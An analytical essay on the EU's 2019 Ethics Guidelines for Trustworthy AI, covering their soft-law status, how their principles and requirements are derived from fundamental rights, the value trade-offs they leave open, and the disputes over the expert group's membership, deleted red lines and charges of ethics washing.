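# Value commitments in AI ethics guidelines and the trade-offs they create for legislators and developers

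## What ethics guidelines are and how they make value claims

An AI ethics guideline is a written set of demands about how people ought to design, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI), and it has no legal force of its own. Companies, non-governmental organisations, scientific institutions, states and groups of states all publish them. In *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, Rochel (2022) collected a non-exhaustive set of 41 guidelines to ask which ones deserve to count as law. Two prominent international examples are the 2019 AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, and the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. By June 2019, six countries outside the OECD had endorsed its principles, and ministers of the G20 economies had agreed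 on a non-binding set derived from them, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019).

The European Union's counterpart is the April 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (the Guidelines). The Guidelines are long for their kind, at 41 pages, because they set out four ethical principles, then seven more concrete requirements, and then a list of questions for people building AI systems.

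Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*, points to timing as a reason for governments to start with ethics guidelines rather than laws. AI changes fast and legislation, though it has democratic backing, is slow, so a guideline can appear before a law does. Larsson cautions, however, that many guidelines overlap with existing legislation, that it is often unclear how the two should interact, and that guidelines tend to contain many aspirations but few procedures.

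### From expert group to checklist

In April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published an AI strategy that promised an ethical and legal framework alongside more investment and preparation for economic change. In June it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), whose 52 members came from 28 countries and from universities, companies and civil society. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group had to write ethics guidelines for people working with AI, and policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and member states. Smuha explains that competing sets of AI principles were already multiplying, and organisations in the EU could not tell which to follow. The Commission wanted a single, practical European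 framework.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December. The opening page states that the group produced the document without prejudice to its members' individual positions on specific points, so not every sentence necessarily reflects the views of all 52 members. A six-week open consultation then drew more than 500 comments, some of which contradicted one another. The group delivered a revised text in March 2019, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper that welcomed the work. The revised text was published on 8 April.

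The questions at the end of the Guidelines were provisional. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, the group ran a pilot in which organisations tried them and gave feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum. According to the page that accompanies the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the pilot led to the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in July 2020, a checklist for developers and deployers who want to put the seven requirements into practice. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring program. Developers and deployers fill in the checklist themselves, and nobody else checks their answers.

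### How a text that binds nobody can matter in law

Lawyers call rules of this sort soft law. Linda Senden's definition, discussed in Merijn Chamon's *Soft Law and Challenges to Access to Justice*, covers rules of conduct in instruments that are not legally binding but may have indirect legal effects, and that aim at practical effects. Láncos (2019) credits the same wording to another scholar, Snyder, and calls it perhaps the most widely accepted definition.

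Chamon finds it rather vague and turns to a sharper, two-part test by Fabien Terpan. A norm is hard law if it lays down a sufficiently clear obligation and someone can enforce it. Otherwise, it is soft law. The Guidelines plainly fail on enforcement, since no authority can fine a company for ignoring them. They mostly fail on obligation too, because a demand such as "be fair" leaves so much open.

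Soft law still comes up in court. The EU's treaty provides for recommendations but states that they have no binding force. In *Belgium v Commission*, a judgment quoted in the Academy of European Law's training material (ERA, 2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, described the power to issue them as one "to exhort and to persuade". An older case, *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), shows most clearly what this means for a judge. The labour tribunal hearing Grimaldi's dispute with the Belgian fund for occupational diseases asked the Court about the effect of two Commission recommendations from the 1960s, one of which proposed a common European schedule of such diseases.

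The Court held that a recommendation cannot create rights that a person can rely on before a national court. But a recommendation can still affect how courts interpret binding law, because national courts must take it into consideration when they decide a dispute, particularly where it helps them interpret national measures that implement it or is meant to supplement binding EU rules.

The point has remained relevant since the 1980s. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021) concerned guidelines of the European Banking Authority, an EU agency. Agence Europe's *Court interprets scope of European Banking Authority's powers* reports that the agency read the judgment to mean that its guidelines are not binding but that national courts should still consider them.

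Neither ruling settles anything about the AI Guidelines, because both concern texts from bodies that EU law empowers to issue them, whereas the expert group only advised the Commission. Chamon notes that when the Commission publishes guidelines on competition law, it limits its own discretion, because it is also the main enforcer, and companies can plan accordingly. The expert group had no enforcement role and therefore no discretion to limit. Rochel concludes that whether ethics guidelines are soft law depends on which understanding of law one defends, and suspects that some issuers call their guidelines soft law to give ethics the appearance of law.

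### Describing, evaluating, prescribing

A statement is normative if it says what is good, required, permitted or forbidden, rather than what is the case. Rochel excluded documents from the collection if they made no normative statements and merely explained how an AI system works or listed its advantages and disadvantages. A normative statement need not be binding. For example, "You should visit your grandmother" is normative but not legally enforceable.

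The Guidelines mix normative statements with factual ones. "AI systems can either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model" is a description, which an engineer can check by looking at AI systems. It comes from the group's definition of AI, which Larsson quotes and which the group repeated in the glossary of the Guidelines. When the group writes that AI is not an end in itself but a promising means to human flourishing, it makes an evaluation. It ranks AI below human flourishing and commends AI for what it might bring about. Judging whether that is right requires a view of what makes a human life go well, as well as knowledge of AI systems. When the group writes that AI systems should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate people, it makes a prescription, which whoever builds or runs the systems must follow even though the sentence is grammatically about the systems themselves.

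Most value claims in such texts rely on all of these at once. For example, the European Commission writes in its summary of the fairness requirement that "Unfair bias must be avoided", because it could marginalize vulnerable groups and worsen prejudice. The full argument is as follows.

1. Biased systems tend to marginalise vulnerable groups. (A prediction, which evidence can support or undermine.)
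2. Marginalising vulnerable groups is bad. (An evaluation.)
3. Those who build and run AI systems must therefore avoid unfair bias. (A prescription.)

Someone who rejects the conclusion may doubt the prediction, or may accept it but think that some other benefit outweighs the harm. They may also grant both premises but deny that the duty belongs to a software company rather than a parliament. The conclusion follows from the premises only with a further assumption about who has to act, which guidelines often leave unstated.

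Some words make it harder to separate factual claims from value claims. Philosophers call words such as "fair" and "manipulate" thick because they both describe and judge. Someone who says that a shopping app manipulates its customers is describing how it influences them, roughly by working around their reasoning, and also condemning it. A marketing department could accept the description but use "nudge" or "personalise" instead. "Harm" is also a thick word, so the warning that well-meant AI systems can cause unintentional harm contains a value judgment, even though it sounds factual. "Bias" may be a neutral term for systematic error when a statistician uses it, so the adjective in "unfair bias" makes the judgment explicit.

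Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive part of a term like "manipulation" can be separated from the value judgement it carries. If it can, a developer could write a neutral description of manipulation, test a product against it, and leave the judging to others. Otherwise, nobody can identify cases of manipulation without already sharing some of the disapproval the word expresses, and every test for it includes a value judgement. The second view seems closer to what happens in practice. Two engineers who agree on all of a system's error rates can still disagree about whether it is fair, and choosing which error rate to look at is not a purely technical decision.

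Daly and colleagues distinguish strong normativity, which tells people what is right, from weak normativity, which draws attention to blind spots and neglected issues. They favour the weak form for AI ethics because, they argue, people who feel constrained from outside tend to do what they are supposed to stop doing. They present this as a general tendency, not a finding about AI developers, so it is weak evidence for how guidelines should be drafted. The expert group chose the strong form, at least in its language. The Guidelines use "should" and "must" throughout, though compliance is voluntary.

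### Values, tensions and trade-offs

A spam filter can illustrate the rest of the vocabulary. A value is something worth having or protecting, and therefore a reason to choose one option over another. The filter involves at least two values, the privacy of people's mail and their safety from fraud. A principle turns values into a general ethical demand, such as prevention of harm, which is one of the four principles in the Guidelines. A requirement is more concrete and closer to the work of building the system. One of the seven requirements in the Guidelines, technical robustness and safety, includes accuracy, so the filter should catch fraudulent messages and let real ones through. Under another, privacy and data governance, the provider should respect the confidentiality of the mail.

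Now suppose that the filter improves as its makers train it on more real messages. Accuracy is then a reason to use every customer's mail, and privacy is a reason to leave it alone. This is a tension, which means that two principles or requirements favor different decisions. A tension doesn't always force the provider to give something up. If a filter trained only on volunteers' mail catches 99 of every 100 fraudulent messages, and one trained on everybody's mail also catches 99, the provider can use only the volunteers' mail and protect other customers' privacy without losing accuracy.

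If the volunteers' filter catches only 95, the provider faces a trade-off, meaning it can have more of one value only by accepting less of another. It can avoid reading the other customers' mail, but four more frauds in every hundred will get through. These numbers are invented, but even real ones would only describe the options. Someone would still have to decide how much privacy is worth, and for whom, given that the customers who lose money to fraud may not be the ones who cared about privacy.

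The stakes can be far higher in criminal sentencing. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, uses the example of sentencing algorithms to ask what decision-makers should do when the usual values in AI guidelines (accuracy, privacy, non-discrimination and transparency) conflict.

### Who has to act

The expert group wrote primarily for "AI practitioners", a term that, in the definition Smuha quotes, covers everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI systems, except end-users and consumers. Under the Guidelines, developers should build the requirements into design and development, and deployers should make sure that the systems they use and the services they offer meet them. End-users and the wider society should know about the requirements and be able to ask that others uphold them.

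That last role depends on legislators, because a request has little effect if the other side can refuse it. The group wrote that the Guidelines are not legal advice and do not replace current or future regulation. Under accountability, it calls for adequate and accessible redress for people whom an AI system has wronged. A company can choose to open a complaints desk, but customers of a company without one have a claim against it only if the law gives them one. Competition is a second difficulty. The email provider that protects its customers' privacy but lets through more fraud may lose them to a less scrupulous rival, which voluntary guidelines do not restrain.

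The group's second task was to advise the EU institutions and member states on policy, including regulation. Larsson recounts that Ursula von der Leyen, as a candidate for president of the Commission in 2019, promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first hundred days. The Commission first published a White Paper in February 2020, a consultation document with options for regulating AI. In April 2021 it proposed what became the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI.

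## How the EU guidelines derive requirements from rights

Companies are free to ignore the Guidelines, but the expert group justifies them by saying that their demands come from rights Europeans already accept. It begins with the fundamental rights in the EU treaties, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. It derives the four principles from these rights, then the seven requirements, and finally the questions at the end. Most steps add something, often a value judgement that the rights do not contain, so someone can accept the rights without having to accept the questions.

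### The chain and where it came from

The group picks out five families of rights that matter most for AI: human dignity; the freedom of the individual; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity; and citizens' rights, such as the right to see public documents.

*Artificial intelligence and human rights* (Sartor, 2020) summarises the four principles that the guidelines derive from fundamental rights. Respect for human autonomy means that people who interact with AI keep control over their own lives, and that systems build up their skills rather than manipulate or herd them. Prevention of harm means that systems neither cause harm nor make it worse. Fairness requires a just distribution of benefits and burdens and freedom from unfair bias (its substantive side), and that people can contest a decision and get redress (its procedural side). Explicability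 means that organisations are open about what their systems do and can explain decisions to the people they affect.

In a footnote to the final text, the group links its principles to articles of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It links autonomy to dignity and liberty, prevention of harm to physical and mental integrity, fairness to non-discrimination and solidarity, and explicability to the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial. The group then connects each requirement to one or two of these principles.

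| Requirement | What it includes | Principle behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability | prevention of harm |
| Privacy and data governance | privacy, quality of data, access to data | prevention of harm |
| Transparency | traceability, explainability, communication | explicability |
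| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, stakeholder participation | fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | sustainability, social impact, democracy | fairness and prevention of harm |
| Accountability | auditability, reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, redress | fairness |

The connections between rights, principles and requirements are loose. The group mostly writes that one item is "closely linked" to another, which is weaker than saying that one follows from the other. Privacy, for example, is a fundamental right with its own articles in the Charter, yet it enters the requirements as a way of preventing harm. If an employee of an email provider reads a customer's emails and never tells anyone, the employee has violated the customer's privacy, arguably without harming the customer. The right to privacy therefore covers this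 case more easily than the principle of preventing harm does.

Other writers connect the levels differently. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) associates explicability with accountability as well as transparency. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, fits requirements adapted from the Guidelines to five principles. It places stakeholder participation under beneficence, the duty to do good, whereas the group places it under fairness. That the requirements can be fitted to a different list of principles suggests that they do not depend strictly on the principles.

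The list of principles came from medical ethics and a survey of AI documents, not from a reading of the Charter. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence took the five principles in its December 2018 draft from AI4People, a project that had sorted dozens of principles from earlier AI documents under four headings: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed those four for medical ethics, and AI4People added explicability. This origin does not make the principles wrong, since people often find the best argument for a rule after they have adopted it.

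In its draft, the group gives an example that runs from dignity to autonomy to informed consent. If human beings are valuable simply because they are human, the group reasons, they should be free to make choices about their own lives, and for that they need enough information to accept or refuse an AI system. The group then acknowledges that the relationship only "appears to be linear", because values often come before rights or principles. It also calls rights the bedrock of the principles and ethics the foundation of rights.

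A justification can still succeed if the rights and the requirements support each other. Philosophers often justify moral views by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together, a method known as reflective equilibrium. But under this method, the rights alone cannot settle a dispute about a requirement, because people's views about the requirement also affect how they interpret the rights.

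### Rights as law and rights as morality

A fundamental right can be a legal entitlement or a moral claim. As a legal entitlement, it binds particular bodies and a court can enforce it. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law, but it generally does not bind software companies directly. As a moral claim, the same right belongs to everyone because they are human, whether or not any law recognises it, and anybody can violate it.

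The group writes that "rights" in the Guidelines means moral claims. It defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, puts legal rights under "lawful", and gives no guidance on that part. Smuha reports that the group separated law from ethics because people who commented on the draft complained that it conflated the two. Some also suspected ethics-washing, the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. A small legal task force then revised the text, made lawfulness a separate component, and cleared up the confusion about rights.

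Because the group reads the rights as moral rather than legal, it can avoid giving legal advice and set requirements that go beyond the law. If it had relied on legal rights, it would have had to say what the Charter requires of a bank or a hospital. Sartor gives the example of a targeted advertisement that is unethical but not misleading or aggressive enough to break consumer law. A moral right against manipulation still covers it. Sartor adds that lawmakers should not turn every ethical duty into a legal one, because enforcing them all would constantly interfere with people's autonomy in matters on which they widely disagree.

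Because the guidelines set the law aside and treat rights as moral rights, they lose some certainty. In the draft, the group recommends building on rights partly because decades of agreed application in the EU have made them clear and predictable. But that clarity came from legislation and court judgments, which concern legal rights. A higher court can settle a disagreement between lower courts about a legal right, but a developer and a customer who disagree about a moral right have nobody to appeal to.

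*Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) sees the double meaning as a strength, because a language that is both moral and legal can address both the moral and legal sides of the problem. *Algorithmic accountability*, by Access Now, a digital-rights organisation with a member in the group, similarly argues that the principles draw force from their explicit basis in human rights, and that this basis helps compensate for the weakness of voluntary texts. This seems right for lawmakers. A parliament that wants to make fairness binding can build on rights it already recognises, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) calls the Guidelines the backbone of the AI Act's approach to trustworthiness. The basis in rights is less helpful to a developer who has to decide what a right requires of one product.

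### From bodily integrity to accuracy

Article 3 of the Charter gives everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity and sets medical rules on informed consent and reproductive cloning. The matching principle in the guidelines is that AI systems should neither cause nor exacerbate harm or otherwise adversely affect human beings. Part of this principle follows from the right. For example, a surgical robot that cuts the wrong tissue violates the patient's integrity, so anyone who respects the right has to avoid building such a robot.

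However, the principle is much wider than the right to the integrity of the person. In its draft, the group counts financial and social harms alongside physical and psychological ones, and it extends the principle to animals and the environment. The right does not protect savings or the environment, so the group made a further judgement that these matter too. The phrase "adversely affect" also needs a standard for deciding which adverse effects are wrong. If a bank's system correctly rejects someone who could not have repaid a loan, it affects that person adversely, but few people would call that a wrong.

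The next step, from prevention of harm to technical robustness, depends mostly on facts. Systems that malfunction, or that attackers can tamper with, injure people, so anyone who wants to prevent harm has a reason to build systems that withstand errors and attacks. Engineers can test whether a particular measure works. But the step also involves one value judgement, that some harm is acceptable. Under the requirement, developers should minimise unintentional harm and prevent only unacceptable harm. The principle did not allow for acceptable harm, and the group does not say how much is acceptable.

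Accuracy, which comes under robustness, is a system's ability to make correct judgements, predictions or decisions. Suppose that a clinic screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer. One system misses 1 cancer and raises 50 false alarms. Another misses 3 cancers and raises 10 false alarms. The second is more accurate, with 13 errors instead of 51, but it misses two more cancers. A clinic that mainly wants to prevent harm may well choose the less accurate system. Accuracy can also increase harm if the system has a bad purpose. Sartor mentions AI that induces consumers to take out bad loans or to gamble, and such a system does more damage the better it predicts who will give in.

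The checklist in the Guidelines includes questions about whether the organisation has decided what level and definition of accuracy its system needs, and whether it can tell when the system makes an unacceptable number of wrong predictions. These are good questions, but the organisation has to supply the answers. In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, a close reading of the Guidelines, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) point out that the "you" in the checklist can only be an owner or senior manager, since ordinary users and junior employees have no data sets of their own to assess. A requirement derived from the patient's integrity therefore leaves a manager to decide how many errors the patient should put up with.

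### From justice to transparency

The closest link between a right and a requirement in the Guidelines comes from Article 47, the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial. If a bank's system refuses a woman a mortgage and she suspects that it marked her down because of her sex, she can go to court. But she will struggle to show a judge what went wrong if she cannot find out which factors counted. The group likewise argues that nobody can properly contest a decision without such information. Some duty to explain therefore follows from the right, because people need explanations to use it.

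The principle of explicability is again broader than Article 47, which concerns violations of legal rights. The principle covers AI decisions in general and includes people whom they affect only indirectly. The group also says that explicability should build and maintain users' trust and, in the draft, makes it a precondition for informed consent. These purposes require different explanations. To contest the refusal, the woman needs the reasons afterwards, in enough detail to find a mistake. To give informed consent, she needs information before she applies. Reassurance might be enough to make her trust the bank, but it might also make her less likely to look for the mistake. Article 47 supports only the explanation that helps her contest the decision, so giving the others equal importance requires another argument.

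Transparency, the requirement that follows, has three parts. Traceability means keeping records of the data and processes behind a decision, without which nobody can explain it. Explainability covers the reasons for the decision. Communication includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. The requirement also applies to business models, meaning roughly what the organisation wants from the system and how it earns money with it. The woman does not need to know that to contest the refusal. The group evidently thinks that people should know whose interests a system serves, which is a reasonable view but does not appear earlier in the derivation.

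The transparency requirement partly restates existing law, although it seems to follow from a moral principle. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* traces it to four articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. These articles set out what organisations must tell people about the use of their data and limit decisions that computers make alone.

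The checklist includes the question of whether the organisation has ensured an explanation that all users can understand. The user of a mortgage system is arguably the bank's clerk, and the applicant may never touch it, so a bank could truthfully answer yes even if the applicant learned nothing. This is probably loose drafting, because the group says elsewhere that people should be able to demand an explanation whenever a system significantly affects their lives. But an organisation that works only from the checklist will not see that stronger statement.

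### What the group takes for granted

Several commitments in the guidelines are not derived from the rights. One is the "human-centric" approach, under which human beings have unique primacy in civil, political, economic and social life. The Charter protects human beings, but someone could accept every article in it and still think that an animal's suffering counts as much as similar suffering in a person. The group also asks developers to consider other living beings, without saying how much they count.

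Another assumption is that AI is a means to human flourishing. In the draft's opening summary, the group takes it as given that "on the whole, AI's benefits outweigh its risks". This claim combines a forecast with a judgement about how to weigh benefits against risks, and the summary gives no evidence for the forecast. Rights cannot support the forecast either, because they are standards for how to treat people and don't predict the effects of a technology.

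The group called trust its "north star" in the draft and its "foundational ambition" in the final text. It argues that people will get the full benefits of AI only if they can trust it. This treats trust as a way to get people to adopt AI, which is different from saying that AI should deserve trust because people have rights. The argument is also partly empirical, and people do use products they distrust. Critics have disputed both trust and human primacy as aims.

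The last is competitiveness. Stamboliev and Christiaens quote the group's hope that producers will gain a competitive advantage from trustworthy AI. They also observe that the group assumes the future will be immersed in AI when it asks what kind of "AI-immersed future" Europe wants. The Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business, which supports a company's freedom to sell AI but does not imply that Europe should lead the market.

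These assumptions affect the burden of proof. If AI is beneficial on the whole and Europe has to compete, the natural question about a proposed system is how to build it acceptably, whereas someone who started from rights alone might first ask whether it should be built at all. The group does say that a system should not go ahead in its current form if its conflicts between values have no ethically acceptable solution, but abandoning a system is the exception.

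### Who decides what is unfair

The group added qualifiers when it revised the draft. In the draft, individual freedom required protection from coercion, surveillance, deception and manipulation. In the final text on the European Commission's website, it requires mitigation of "illegitimate" coercion, "unjustified" surveillance, deception and "unfair" manipulation. Freedom from bias became freedom from "unfair" bias. The draft defined autonomy as freedom from subordination to AI systems or coercion by them, while under the final text the systems should not "unjustifiably" subordinate or coerce people.

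The change is justified because the unqualified versions are too strong. An electronic tag coerces the offender who wears it, but a court may have been right to order it. A model that predicts breast cancer should do so far more often for women than for men, even though this means treating the sexes differently.

The qualifiers, however, remove much of the sentences' content. Everyone agrees that nobody should coerce people unjustifiably, even those who coerce others, because they usually think they have a justification. People disagree about which coercion is justified, and the sentence doesn't specify which. "Unfair" bias has the same problem, since two companies could both promise to avoid it and then build hiring systems that treat the same applicants differently.

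The duty to explain decisions applies only "to the extent possible", which is partly a technical limit. Some models are so complex that nobody can say why they produced a particular output, but the organisation's choice of model also affects whether an explanation is possible. A bank could use a simple scoring formula and list every factor in it, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. Whether an explanation counts as possible then depends on how much accuracy the bank should give up for it, which is a question of value. The group partly addresses this by expecting more explanation when an error would have more serious consequences, so a parole decision needs far more than a shopping recommendation. Where nobody can explain an output, it suggests substitutes such as records and audits.

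Hedges like these are common. Ryan and Stahl, in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, analysed 91 guidelines and found that their tone ranged from dogmatic "must do" principles to "if possible" recommendations. The EU text contains both kinds of language. Qualifiers are also easily lost, as when Sartor's summary of explicability omits "to the extent possible" and so makes the duty to explain unconditional.

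The group would probably reply that it left these judgements open on purpose. It rightly writes in the draft that no ethics code can replace ethical reasoning, which has to be sensitive to details that general guidelines cannot capture. A longer list of rules would not change this. But the organisation that wants to use the system is usually the one doing the reasoning, and it has an interest in concluding that its own bias is fair and any coercion it uses is justified.

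### Weighing benefits and refusing to weigh

Consequentialist theories in ethics judge actions by their outcomes. Under utilitarianism, the best known of these, people should produce the greatest total well-being. Deontological theories hold that some actions are wrong even when their outcomes are good, and theories of rights are usually deontological. The Guidelines contain both kinds of reasoning. They compare outcomes when they state that the overall benefits of AI systems should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals. But they also treat some rights as absolute, and human dignity in particular may never be weighed against other considerations. One sentence in the draft combines the two approaches, stating that ethics aims to protect individual rights "while maximizing wellbeing and the common good".

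*Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* draws on the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen to explain how far utilitarianism is from a human rights approach. For utilitarians, only utility ultimately matters, whereas defenders of human rights want people to recognise certain freedoms and accept duties to safeguard them. The article criticises discussions of AI ethics for often overlooking this difference. Suppose a government could considerably improve its social services by scoring every citizen's behaviour. A utilitarian would want to know how large the improvement was. In the draft, the group says governments should never systematically score citizens, however large the improvement.

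A developer can respect dignity and still weigh benefits against risks by first ruling out any option that violates dignity and then comparing the rest. The Guidelines fit this reading but never state it explicitly.

The group says that nobody may balance dignity against other values, but it also describes dignity as the common foundation of all fundamental rights. If every right rests on dignity, then every violation of a right seems to offend dignity to some degree. Either all rights are absolute and nobody may balance any of them, or only some violations reach dignity itself and readers need a way to tell which. The closest thing to a test is the group's statement that people are moral subjects and not "merely" objects to sift, sort and score. Whether a credit-scoring system violates dignity then depends on whether it treats the people it scores merely as objects, which readers must judge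 for themselves.

The comparison of benefits and risks sets overall benefits against individual risks, so the people who gain may not be the people in danger. A small convenience for millions of customers could outweigh a serious risk to a few hundred. The group does not say whether the principle of fairness, which includes a just distribution of benefits and costs, rules this out.

According to Smuha, beneficence was one of the most controversial points in the drafting, and the disagreement was often not between industry and civil society. The drafting group dropped beneficence as a principle but kept much of its content. AI systems should still benefit all human beings, including future generations, under the requirement on societal and environmental well-being.

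The Guidelines probably mix theories partly because the group had to adopt the text by consensus. Smuha describes the choice of a rights-based approach as an important step towards common ground. People can agree that patients have a right to refuse treatment while disagreeing about whether the reason is their dignity or the good results of letting them choose. Members with such disagreements could all sign the Guidelines. A developer whose system would help many people but limit the rights of a few still has to choose between the reasons, because they lead to different decisions.

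## Disputes over the guidelines' aims and drafting

Any of the 52 experts could have refused to sign the Guidelines and written a dissenting opinion, but according to Smuha, none did. Within a day of publication, however, one signatory, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, called the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in a German newspaper. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces parts of his article, in which he attacks both the way the group wrote the Guidelines and the idea of trustworthy AI itself. Other critics have asked whose interests the Guidelines serve.

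### Who sat in the group

In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including lobby associations, compared with four ethics experts and ten consumer protection and civil rights organisations. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated decision-making, published their article in English. It had already criticised the draft with a group of Swiss researchers in a response to the consultation, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. In that response, Loi (2019) counted 24 members from business, 17 academics, 5 from civil society and 6 others. The two counts of civil society probably differ because some bodies are hard to classify. Loi, for example, puts the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights under "others".

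Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, which the organisation's member in the group co-wrote, blames the Commission for appointing "a majority of business representatives". This is slightly too strong, since business held at most half the seats on either count. But headcounts don't show some connections, and Klöver and Fanta link three members to the software company SAP: an employee, the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. They also note that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

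Smuha defends the mix on practical grounds. The Guidelines relied on companies applying them voluntarily, so the Commission wanted companies to help write the text. This explains why companies had seats, but not why they had so many. She adds that the group adopted the text by consensus, which kept any one camp from imposing its views on the others. This argument is better, but a consensus rule guards against unwelcome additions more than against deletions, because a few determined opponents can get a sentence removed if everyone has to accept it. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but supporters of a strict ban could hardly count on winning one when business had up to half the votes.

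### From red lines to critical concerns

The best-known deletion is the "red lines", uses of AI that nobody in Europe should pursue. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining them. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, Chinese-style citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that pass themselves off as human. By Metzinger's account, industry members then pushed to have the term removed from the entire document. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, who was also in the group, named the head of Digitaleurope as a driving force. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment, so this account of the industry's role comes from two members who opposed the removal.

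The red lines were removed before the public consultation began, earlier than Metzinger's complaint about the final text might suggest. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by Freshfields, a law firm that had attended some of the workshops, mentions a leaked early draft listing applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the public draft of December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence instead listed "critical concerns raised by AI" and admitted that its members disagreed about how far the listed uses were a concern. People who had not seen the leak therefore could not use the consultation to object to the removal of the red lines.

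The group changed the section's text as well as its heading. In the section on critical concerns, it warns that large-scale scoring of citizens' moral character by public authorities endangers freedom, especially if it is disproportionate or has no clear purpose. This seems to leave room for proportionate scoring with a clear purpose, although a few pages earlier the group had ruled out systematic scoring by governments. It warns that autonomous weapons could start an uncontrollable arms race, but notes that they might reduce civilian casualties. It accepts identification without consent for some purposes, such as detecting fraud. Only the passage on covert AI still reads much like a red line, since the group begins it by stating that people must always know whether they are dealing with a machine.

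Metzinger complained that the final text contained no non-negotiable principles, which isn't quite right because human dignity kept its absolute status. But an absolute principle is much less useful than a red line to someone who wants to stop a particular product. A developer can tell at once whether a ban on facial recognition in public places applies, but can't do so with a rule against offending dignity.

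Red lines are hard to draw, though. Loi found it "entirely unclear" what the group meant by normative citizen scoring, since schools grade pupils and lenders score borrowers. The group thought people should ideally be able to opt out of scoring in limited areas of life. Loi asked why they should be able to opt out of a statistical model used to detect tax evasion if it uses AI, but not otherwise. Email filters also score senders, so a spammer might claim the same right. These are good reasons to define a ban more narrowly, but not to replace it with a concern. Access Now asked the Commission to set Europe's red lines itself, and legislators later included a list of prohibited practices in the AI Act.

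A second deletion, of the draft's section on long-term risks, is harder to blame on industry. These risks included AI that has conscious experiences and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group reasoned that such developments might be very unlikely but could do enormous harm. Metzinger wanted to keep the section, but Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if it stayed. Loi's response advised against including hypothetical harms without scientific evidence. The final text has only a footnote, in which some members call such developments long-term risks and many others call them unrealistic.

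According to Smuha, members argued about this until the last hour of the last meeting, and on the most controversial points they often did not divide by stakeholder group. The dispute over red lines partly fits this pattern, because Bergmann came from a company. Industry may well have got the red lines dropped, but it did not simply dictate the text.

### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger calls what happened "ethics washing", which the draft had already raised suspicions of. He says companies join ethical debates to gain time, because a longer debate delays laws that could disrupt their business. He thinks politicians sometimes do the same. Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on passages the group did not adopt, agreed and shared his disappointment.

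This accusation is partly about motive and partly about effect. Nobody has published direct evidence of the motive in this case, such as a company's internal plan, but there is some evidence of the effect. Klöver and Fanta report that in November 2018 the group interrupted its discussion of laws, which was part of its work on policy recommendations, because it feared finishing the guidelines late. Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, gained time from the interruption, whether or not it had planned to.

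The group published its recommendations in June 2019, less than three months after the Guidelines. Smuha points out that the group called for the EU to explore binding rules on the critical concerns, and to consider compulsory record-keeping, auditing and advance oversight for systems that can significantly affect people's lives. Companies that wanted only to avoid regulation would have had little reason to accept this, although the group asked the EU only to explore and consider these measures.

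Smuha also argues that critics of the Guidelines' voluntary nature are wrong to blame the expert group. The Commission had asked for a non-binding text, and expert groups have no power to make law. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had announced a pause in writing new ones. These points are correct, and they show that the group did not choose soft law over hard law. But the same criticism can still be made of the Commission, which chose both the group's members and its task.

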